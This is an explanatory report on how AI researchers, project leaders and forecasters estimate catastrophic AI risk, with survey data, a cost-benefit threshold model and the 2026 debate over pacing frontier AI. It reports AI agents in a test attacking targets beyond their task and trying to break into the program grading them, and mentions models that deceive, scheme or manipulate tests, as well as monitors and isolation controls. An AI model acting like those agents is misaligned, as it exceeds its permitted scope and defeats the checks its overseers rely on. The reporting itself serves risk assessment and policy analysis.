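# How AI Researchers and Project Leaders Differ on Risk, and Whether Pooled Forecasts Can Change Expert Opinion

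## What is being judged, by whom, and for which decisions

In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a risk estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a specified harm by a specified date. The most disputed harm is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Well-known computer scientists have put the probability of outcomes roughly like this anywhere from under one in ten thousand to near certainty. These estimates matter in practice because a few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable AI models, and a small number of people at those companies decide how cautiously to handle each model.

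Two people can give different risk estimates without disagreeing, because they may have different harms in mind. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the maker of ChatGPT handles dangerous capabilities, "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The threshold is far lower in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, which includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the equivalent document from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, "catastrophic risk" refers to the worst cases, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. A researcher could consistently assign a 30%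 probability to the billion-dollar incident and 1% to extinction.

### Who judges and who decides

Four groups supply most of the estimates. Staff researchers at frontier developers build and test the models. Project leaders, such as chief executives and heads of research, have the authority to start, delay or release a system. Outside academics study AI or its effects from universities and institutes. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, and most have no special training in AI.

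Only the project leaders hold authority over a system. At OpenAI, staff run the tests and compile the results, and the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision.

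Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Its in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. The board and a separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally hear of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems would pose much of the danger anyway. At Google DeepMind, according to Google (2026), a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases alongside a council of senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet.

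Everyone else advises, often only when invited. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. Its list of outside sources includes academic researchers, domain experts, industry bodies and governments, but not superforecasters. Anthropic wants independent reviewers to publish criticism of its Risk Reports and excludes reviewing organisations with a financial stake in the company, but gives reviewers no veto. A university professor who puts the risk at 20% can therefore change what happens to a model only by persuading someone who has the authority, or someone who can overrule that person.

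### Three decisions and what they cost

Isolating a system means keeping it away from networks, tools or users that it could harm. OpenAI had to isolate its models in the summer of 2026, after AI agents it was testing hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI development (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*). It immediately paused the use of its frontier models on research machines wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI then announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a different model still in development, had reached its highest threshold for cyberattack ability. It began to require isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new rules.

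OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Engineers had to clear workloads one at a time, and a significant number of those involving Astra were still idle. The company also expanded its automated monitors, which it estimates use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they watch. When a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the work.

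Isolating a model from the outside is attractive because it limits the damage the model can do, whatever its goals. But it also limits the model's useful work, which is a real drawback for a company whose customers pay for models that browse, write code and operate other software.

Value testing, which companies call alignment evaluation, checks what goals and dispositions a system acts on before anyone relies on it. OpenAI treats it as a separate ground for trusting a model. To claim "value alignment", the company would have to show that the model avoids harmful actions in unfamiliar settings without being told to, and that it shows very little sign of deception or scheming. Testers look for counter-evidence by building situations and requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and by reviewing records of how earlier models behaved in use. The tests take staff and computing power, but the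 bigger burden is the delay while the company waits for results. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

Passing a test is not conclusive. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep making a strong case that its models won't commit sabotage, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A test also reduces risk only if someone is prepared to act on a bad result.

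Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. OpenAI's measures that August included a limited form of pacing, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for much more, arguing that developers should slow the rate of improvement so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up.

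Pacing AI development hurts people who would have benefited from better AI sooner. Amodei, who expects AI to help cure most major diseases, mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Pacing can also put a company behind its competitors. Anthropic once committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, attribute the change to the company's fear that if it slowed while others did not, less careful developers would take the lead. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Devor relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company was open to slowing down but doubted that competitors would want to coordinate.

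### How a probability enters a decision

Suppose that a precaution costs C. Let p be the probability of the harm if the developer does nothing extra, r the share of that risk which the precaution removes, and L the size of the loss if the harm occurs, in the same units as C. The precaution lowers the probability by p × r, so on average it saves p × r × L. It is worth taking if

p × r × L > C, which is the same as p > C / (r × L).

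Suppose a precaution costs 5 and halves the risk of losing 1,000. The threshold for taking it is a risk of 5 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 1%. A project leader who believes the risk is 0.4% expects the precaution to save 2 and declines to spend 5 on it. A leader who believes the risk is 3% expects it to save 15 and goes ahead. Neither is careless or irrational, and they may care equally about the outcome. The table keeps the two leaders' risk estimates fixed and changes one other quantity at a time.

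| Case | p | r | L | C | Expected saving | Threshold for p | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less worried leader | 0.4% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 1% | Decline |
| More worried leader | 3% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 15 | 1% | Take |
| More worried, dearer precaution | 3% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 10% | Decline |
| More worried, weaker precaution | 3% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 5% | Decline |
| More worried, counts a tenth of the loss | 3% | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 1.5 | 10% | Decline |
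| Less worried, counts five times the loss | 0.4% | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.2% | Take |

A mistake about p changes a leader's decision only if it puts them on the wrong side of the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, a leader will make the same choice whether they put p at 3% or 20%, but moving from 0.4% to 1.2% reverses the choice. More burdensome precautions have higher thresholds, so a leader who puts p at 3% can sensibly agree to a secure test environment and refuse a long slowdown.

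Many arguments that seem to be about p are really about r. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That amounts to saying that r can be well above zero. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says this of pacing in particular, claiming that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong if developers spent it on alignment. The case against slowing alone is that r would then be near zero, or even negative if the developers who carry on are the less careful ones.

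The size of the loss, L, depends on values as much as on facts. Somebody who counts the lives of all future generations will set it far higher than somebody who counts only people alive today. It also depends on whose losses are counted. A catastrophe would fall on everyone, and a company's owners would bear only a small share of it, whereas the company itself pays for the delayed product and the idle machines. A leader who weighs only the company's own losses can agree exactly with an outside critic on the probability, p, and still refuse the precaution, and no forecast will settle that disagreement.

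Companies rarely write this calculation down. OpenAI does estimate the probability and severity of harm for several kinds of risk, but it usually takes precautions in response to findings about what a model can do. With Astra, it tightened its controls because it could not rule out a dangerous level of skill, and it published no probability of disaster. Anthropic requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and it advises against the higher levels of security for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks because the resulting costs to innovation "are likely not warranted". This amounts to judging that C exceeds p × r × L without giving a value for any of the four quantities. The inequality is best used to work out what anyone making such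 a judgement must believe.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Suppose the true risk is 3%, and five researchers put it at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Their average is exactly right because the high guesses offset the low ones. These researchers show individual error, the part of a forecaster's mistake that is independent of everyone else's. Now suppose they had answered 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%. Their average would be 0.4%, which is far too low, because they share a bias, meaning an error in the same direction across the group. Asking five hundred more people with the same bias would give a more precise average that was still too low. A leader who relied on it would turn down the precaution in the worked example, although at a true risk of 3% it was worth three times its price.

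People who build AI might share a bias toward underestimating its risk. They read the same papers and hold shares in the same few companies, and those who found the danger overwhelming may never have taken the job. People who chose to study catastrophes for a living could be biased the other way. Nobody knows the true level of risk, so nobody can tell from the answers whether a group is biased. An observer can see only how closely the answers agree, and they would agree closely whether the group was well informed or uniformly mistaken.

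"Consensus" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean a group's central estimate, such as its average or median, or a narrow spread of estimates. The five researchers clustered around 0.4% have a consensus in the second sense, but it is wrong. Most people would not say that the five scattered between 1% and 5% have a consensus, yet their central estimate is correct. Either the central estimate or the spread can change without the other. Alarming news might add one percentage point to everyone's estimate without changing the spread, while a long discussion might bring the estimates closer together and leave the average the same.

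Pooling, also called aggregation, means combining several people's forecasts into one number by a fixed rule, such as taking the median. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as the probability of the event. Either method could change the choice of the leader who believes 0.4% only if it produced a figure above 1% and the leader trusted that figure over their own.

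## How far apart the risk estimates are, and why

The best current measurement comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Its experts are computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and superforecasters and members of the public take part for comparison. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that, within five years, AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

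The estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the institute's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's summary of the wave, gives the median expert estimates as 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The rapid-scenario estimates are five times as high for 2050 and 2100 and more than twelve times as high for 2030, although the summary describes the difference as roughly fivefold.

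A catastrophe of this size would kill over 800 million people and leave most of humanity alive, so these are not estimates of existential catastrophe. A consistent forecaster must give sudden extinction a probability no higher than these estimates. The estimates also exclude scenarios in which AI systems take control without killing many people.

The same people give much higher numbers for smaller harms. The median expert saw a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public's figure was 35%. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. They most often expected it to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. All these answers predate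 the hack of Hugging Face in July.

### Other surveys

A study with a more alarming headline agrees with the panel more than it first appears to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In late 2025, they estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause harms of different severity over the next five years.

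On average, the panel estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as they are. The estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. With practical precautions, the average estimates still exceeded 10% for five risks and 5% for all 24. The risks overlap, so adding the estimates together would count some disasters more than once.

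The median expert in Wave 9 put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress. Much of the gap between that and the Delphi study's 21.5% comes from how the two define catastrophe. In the Delphi study, harm is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. The financial threshold is about five times the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI recorded in 2025, and a severe enough attack could cross it without killing anyone.

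A fairer comparison is with Wave 9's smaller event, which has the same $100 billion threshold. Multiplying the median expert's 62% by the one-in-four chance that the event comes by 2031 gives about 15%. The comparison is rough, because the product of two medians may not match anyone's forecast and 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. Still, 15% is much closer to the Delphi figures than 1% is. For extinction itself, Saeri and colleagues cite a far lower figure of roughly 3% this century, from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

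The most often quoted figure is older. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was not published until October 2025, which can make the answers look more recent than they are. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large expert survey in their early 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

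The gap between the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% reflects disagreement among the researchers. At least half answered 5% or less, but a minority gave answers high enough to pull the mean to more than three times the median. Quoting the median as "what AI researchers think" leaves out that minority, while few of the researchers would give the mean as their own estimate. The published Wave 9 medians don't show the spread of answers either, because a median of 10% could come from a group clustered tightly around 10% or from one ranging from zero to 90%.

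### What leaders and staff have said

Project leaders' estimates come mostly from interviews and conference appearances. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" at an Axios conference in September 2025. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, said at the Abundance Summit in March 2024 that he probably agreed with an estimate of about 10% or 20% for AI ending humanity. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, declined to give a number on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025 because it would imply too much precision, though he called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" at a StrictlyVC event in January 2023 but gave no probability.

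Jensen Huang, at the opposite extreme, has answered talk of AI catastrophe with "0% chance". He is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to frontier developers but is not one itself. In the inequality from the previous section, a p of zero means that no precaution is worth anything, however large the loss.

Staff became much more outspoken in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill all humans. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports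 that the estimate is his own, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from present models low.

Only Hubinger put a number on the risk. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) is a collection of these posts. In it, Anna Wang of Anthropic called the fear a common sentiment among her peers, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers share it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the present pace. Coxon's "could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero. That week Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who no longer works for an AI developer, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

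| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Median expert and median superforecaster, same survey | May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% and 70% |
| Panel average, Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
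| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Musk | March 2024 | AI ends humanity | None | 10–20% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | None | 10% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |

Ranking or averaging these rows would be a mistake because one event requires 50 deaths, another requires eight billion, and half the rows have no deadline. Amodei's 25% covers anything he would call going really badly, which might include a lasting dictatorship or a war, so he isn't necessarily more worried about extinction than Hubinger is.

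Estimates of different events can be safely compared only when one event includes the other. If AI kills all humans within a few years, it has also killed more than 10% of them. Hubinger, a specialist, gives the first outcome a more than 10% chance by 2036. The median expert on a broader panel gives the second a 5% chance by 2050, even though that estimate assumes rapid progress and allows 14 more years. Different definitions therefore can't explain the disagreement.

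### Whether leaders are less worried than researchers

None of the surveys above reports project leaders separately, so there is no matched comparison to show that leaders as a group are less worried than the people who work for them. The limited evidence weakly suggests the opposite. Amodei and Musk both gave figures above the median of the 2023 survey, although Amodei was answering a looser question. One person could easily hold both of the Anthropic estimates, from its chief executive and its head of alignment science, without contradiction.

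Estimates vary widely within each group. Leaders range from Huang's zero to Amodei's 25%, and researchers range even more widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has put it below 1%. Coxon's account suggests that companies differ too. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand the stakes and race anyway. This is one former employee's impression, but if it is right, someone's employer would predict their view of the risk better than their rank would.

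Public statements could also hide a gap. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express more fear in private. If that is right, the leaders' published figures are lower than their real estimates. An anonymous survey could settle the matter by asking leaders and staff the same question in the same week, about one harm with one deadline.

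### Different expectations about speed

Different definitions explain only part of the spread. In a review that AI models drafted under the direction of human researchers, Sarma and colleagues conclude that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different views about timelines and risk. One reason is that they expect AI to improve at different speeds, and the Wave 9 figures show how much this matters.

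Suppose, for simplicity, that only the slow and the rapid scenario are possible, and let q be the probability of the rapid one. Someone who accepts the median expert's figures for 2100 has an overall risk estimate of

p = q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%.

The total is 2.8% if q is 10% and 8.4% if q is 80%. Two people who agree on how dangerous each world would be can therefore still give estimates that differ by a factor of three.

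People at frontier developers expect unusually fast progress. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, 91% of the company's responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The survey took place in August 2026 and included 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The study covers capabilities and jobs but does not estimate the risk of catastrophe, so it cannot by itself show whether the staff are more afraid than the public.

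Anthropic staff and the US public disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what it can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group think a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expect AI to manage this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults think AI will never be able to do it, compared with no more than 2% of Anthropic staff.

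Experience with AI accounts for some of this gap. The study asked about eight tasks, from routine email to a Nobel-level discovery. Of the Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expect it to handle at least seven of the eight by 2030, twice the share among those who have never tried it. At Anthropic the share is 96%. The remaining 40-point difference could arise because Anthropic's staff know more about what is in development, or because they work among colleagues who all expect the same thing. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The second would be a shared bias of the kind described in the previous section.

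### Different beliefs about what causes what

People's beliefs differ on more than speed. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points on which optimists and pessimists disagree. They used episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show with many guests from AI. Several language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. The models then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and checked the resulting 9,182 pairs for contradictory premises.

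They sorted the contradictions by type and identified the root ones, which would remain even if the speakers resolved all their other disagreements. The average pair divided as follows.

| What the speakers disagree about | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
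| Values: what is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The last column matters because guests talk about some things more than others. Present facts account for well over a third of what they say but less than a fifth of their disagreement, while forecasts account for a tenth of what they say and a quarter of their disagreement.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safety measures can keep pace with new dangers and whether other AI systems could help the world recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects capable AI to arrive gradually, with countermeasures appearing alongside each new danger and personal AI assistants filtering out attacks by other AI systems. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that there is no second chance after an extinction, so the software would have to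 stay free of errors for a century or more while modifying itself.

If most disagreement about risk is factual, better forecasts could help resolve it. Evidence can show that progress was gradual or that a safeguard failed, but it cannot settle a difference in values.

The result is limited because it comes from podcast guests, a select group of articulate people with strong views. Their private reasons may also differ from the ones they give in public. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which is reassuring about the extraction but doesn't test how the models sorted the disagreements. More important for decisions, guests debating whether AI will destroy humanity have little occasion to disagree about values, because nobody argues for extinction. They would have more occasion if they were asked how many years of delayed medicine they would accept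 to lower the risk by one percentage point. *Why They Disagree* is therefore good evidence about disputes over p, but offers little about disputes over L and C.

### Familiarity with safety research

AI experts also differ in how much they know about the arguments for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He found two clusters, one of people who saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and one of people who expected advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own. Of the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so some people must have believed both.

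Only 21% said they knew a fair amount or more about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the concept were less likely to call the risks overstated. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

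Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it, but the data show only a weak association between unfamiliarity and scepticism. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety than people who find the idea silly.

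Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages. Three warned of dangers from advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the warnings would probably have shifted opinions somewhat, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

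The survey shows a large gap between occupations. On a five-point scale, where 5 means strong agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, which is at most ten people, and probably seven, since every average reported for them is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of them came through a single AI safety fellowship programme. The gap is probably real, because people who think the risks are overstated are unlikely to choose a career in AI safety, but the group is too small to give a reliable estimate of its size.

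### How the question is put, and who answers it

The 2023 survey shows that wording matters. A second group of researchers answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment resulting specifically from human inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the probability should be the same or lower. But the median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. Naming a specific cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. A gap of five percentage points between two different surveys may therefore reflect only the wording.

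Forecasts of timing are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. The same researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116, as Sarma and colleagues note. Deployment takes longer than invention, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. Even when the definition stays the same, different framings move the median by 10 to 15 years.

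Survey results also reflect only the people who reply. About 15% of those contacted responded to the 2023 survey, and about 10% responded to Field's, who warns that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Social media posts are an even more selective sample. A researcher who thinks the risk is one in a thousand has little reason to say so during a public alarm, and few people would share the post. The September statements show that some senior staff at several companies are seriously concerned, but not how common that concern is.

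People also take or leave jobs because of their views on risk. Coxon left Anthropic because of his fears, so a survey of its staff in October would have missed him. If the most worried people resign and the least worried never join a safety team, estimates from different parts of the industry will diverge even if no one changes their mind.

### Financial interest

Financial interests could push the estimates in either direction. A company that admits to a high risk invites regulation and gives its staff a reason to leave, so its leaders have a motive to play down the risk. But admitting to a high risk also advertises how powerful the company's product is. The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested to the BBC that some of the September warnings might reflect marketing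 pressure as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public.

Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, denied it. According to Zeteo, he wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% higher chance of survival. He risks nothing by making this offer, since nobody can take him up on it. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity because it meant giving up a job, but sincere people can still be wrong.

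None of the surveys measures how much respondents' estimates depend on what they own. The superforecasters are the nearest thing to a control group, since most have no career in AI to protect. Their estimate for the smaller harm event in Wave 9 was higher than the experts', at 70% against 62%, so financial interest isn't needed to explain concern about harms of that size. This result can't be extended to extinction, because there are no deaths to count and no past cases from which a generalist could work out a rate.

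## Slow together, stop, or let each company decide

A developer needs more than a risk estimate to decide what to do about the risk. Amodei, who has given one of the highest estimates of any project leader, wants developers to keep improving AI but to coordinate on a slower pace. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants governments to stop them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks each company can judge for itself when its models need more time.

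### The case for slowing together

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier at once. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

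They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is why the statement was so easy to sign. People could support it even if they doubted it was time to slow down, and without endorsing any particular view of the danger.

The published list has 1,171 names, but Fist and Khan put the number at more than 1,300 in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an analysis from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Several signatories are project leaders, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Zhao's own chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown two months later.

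Their personal comments show how much they differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that only coordination can slow. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites two supporters who were more reluctant. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The signatures are strong evidence that senior staff want the ability to slow AI research, but they don't show how many would use it now.

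In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind and now wanting to pace frontier AI development. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The other is the hack of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was slight, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm of agents with the same dispositions could have caused a catastrophe. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

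That argument assumes that abilities will grow faster than dispositions improve, which Amodei expects to happen unless there is a slowdown. He sees the incident as a problem for the whole industry because milder versions have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei did not always think a slowdown was worthwhile. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause, with Musk among its backers. Amodei says this made little sense because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate. Besides work on alignment, a slowdown now would give researchers time to learn to interpret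 what happens inside a model, test more thoroughly, and run their operations with fewer mistakes.

A sceptic could use the same analogy to argue that if bacteria taught researchers nothing about humans, today's models may teach them little about a system far more capable than any human. Amodei's argument depends on today's models being informative about the dangerous ones, and he cites the richness of current findings as his reason to think they are.

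His plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators lasting access to their work, as Anthropic has already committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. He doesn't insist on this order. The Indian Express reports that he would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and work up to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, the United States would keep advanced chips from China, because a wider American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate.

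### Why not simply stop, according to Amodei

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

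He also explains why a company that fears AI should build it. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is to show that careful practices are compatible with commercial success and then let market pressure spread them. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a company at the front of the field, and that being there accelerates the whole field.

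Amodei's most direct legislative proposal for pacing is a waiting period. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to build its successors, and a government agency could lengthen the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. The model suggests that the rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are highly uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They are still far below the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. To reach that, the waiting period would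 have to be longer, or other limits would have to provide most of the delay.

### Support from other leaders, and what they left open

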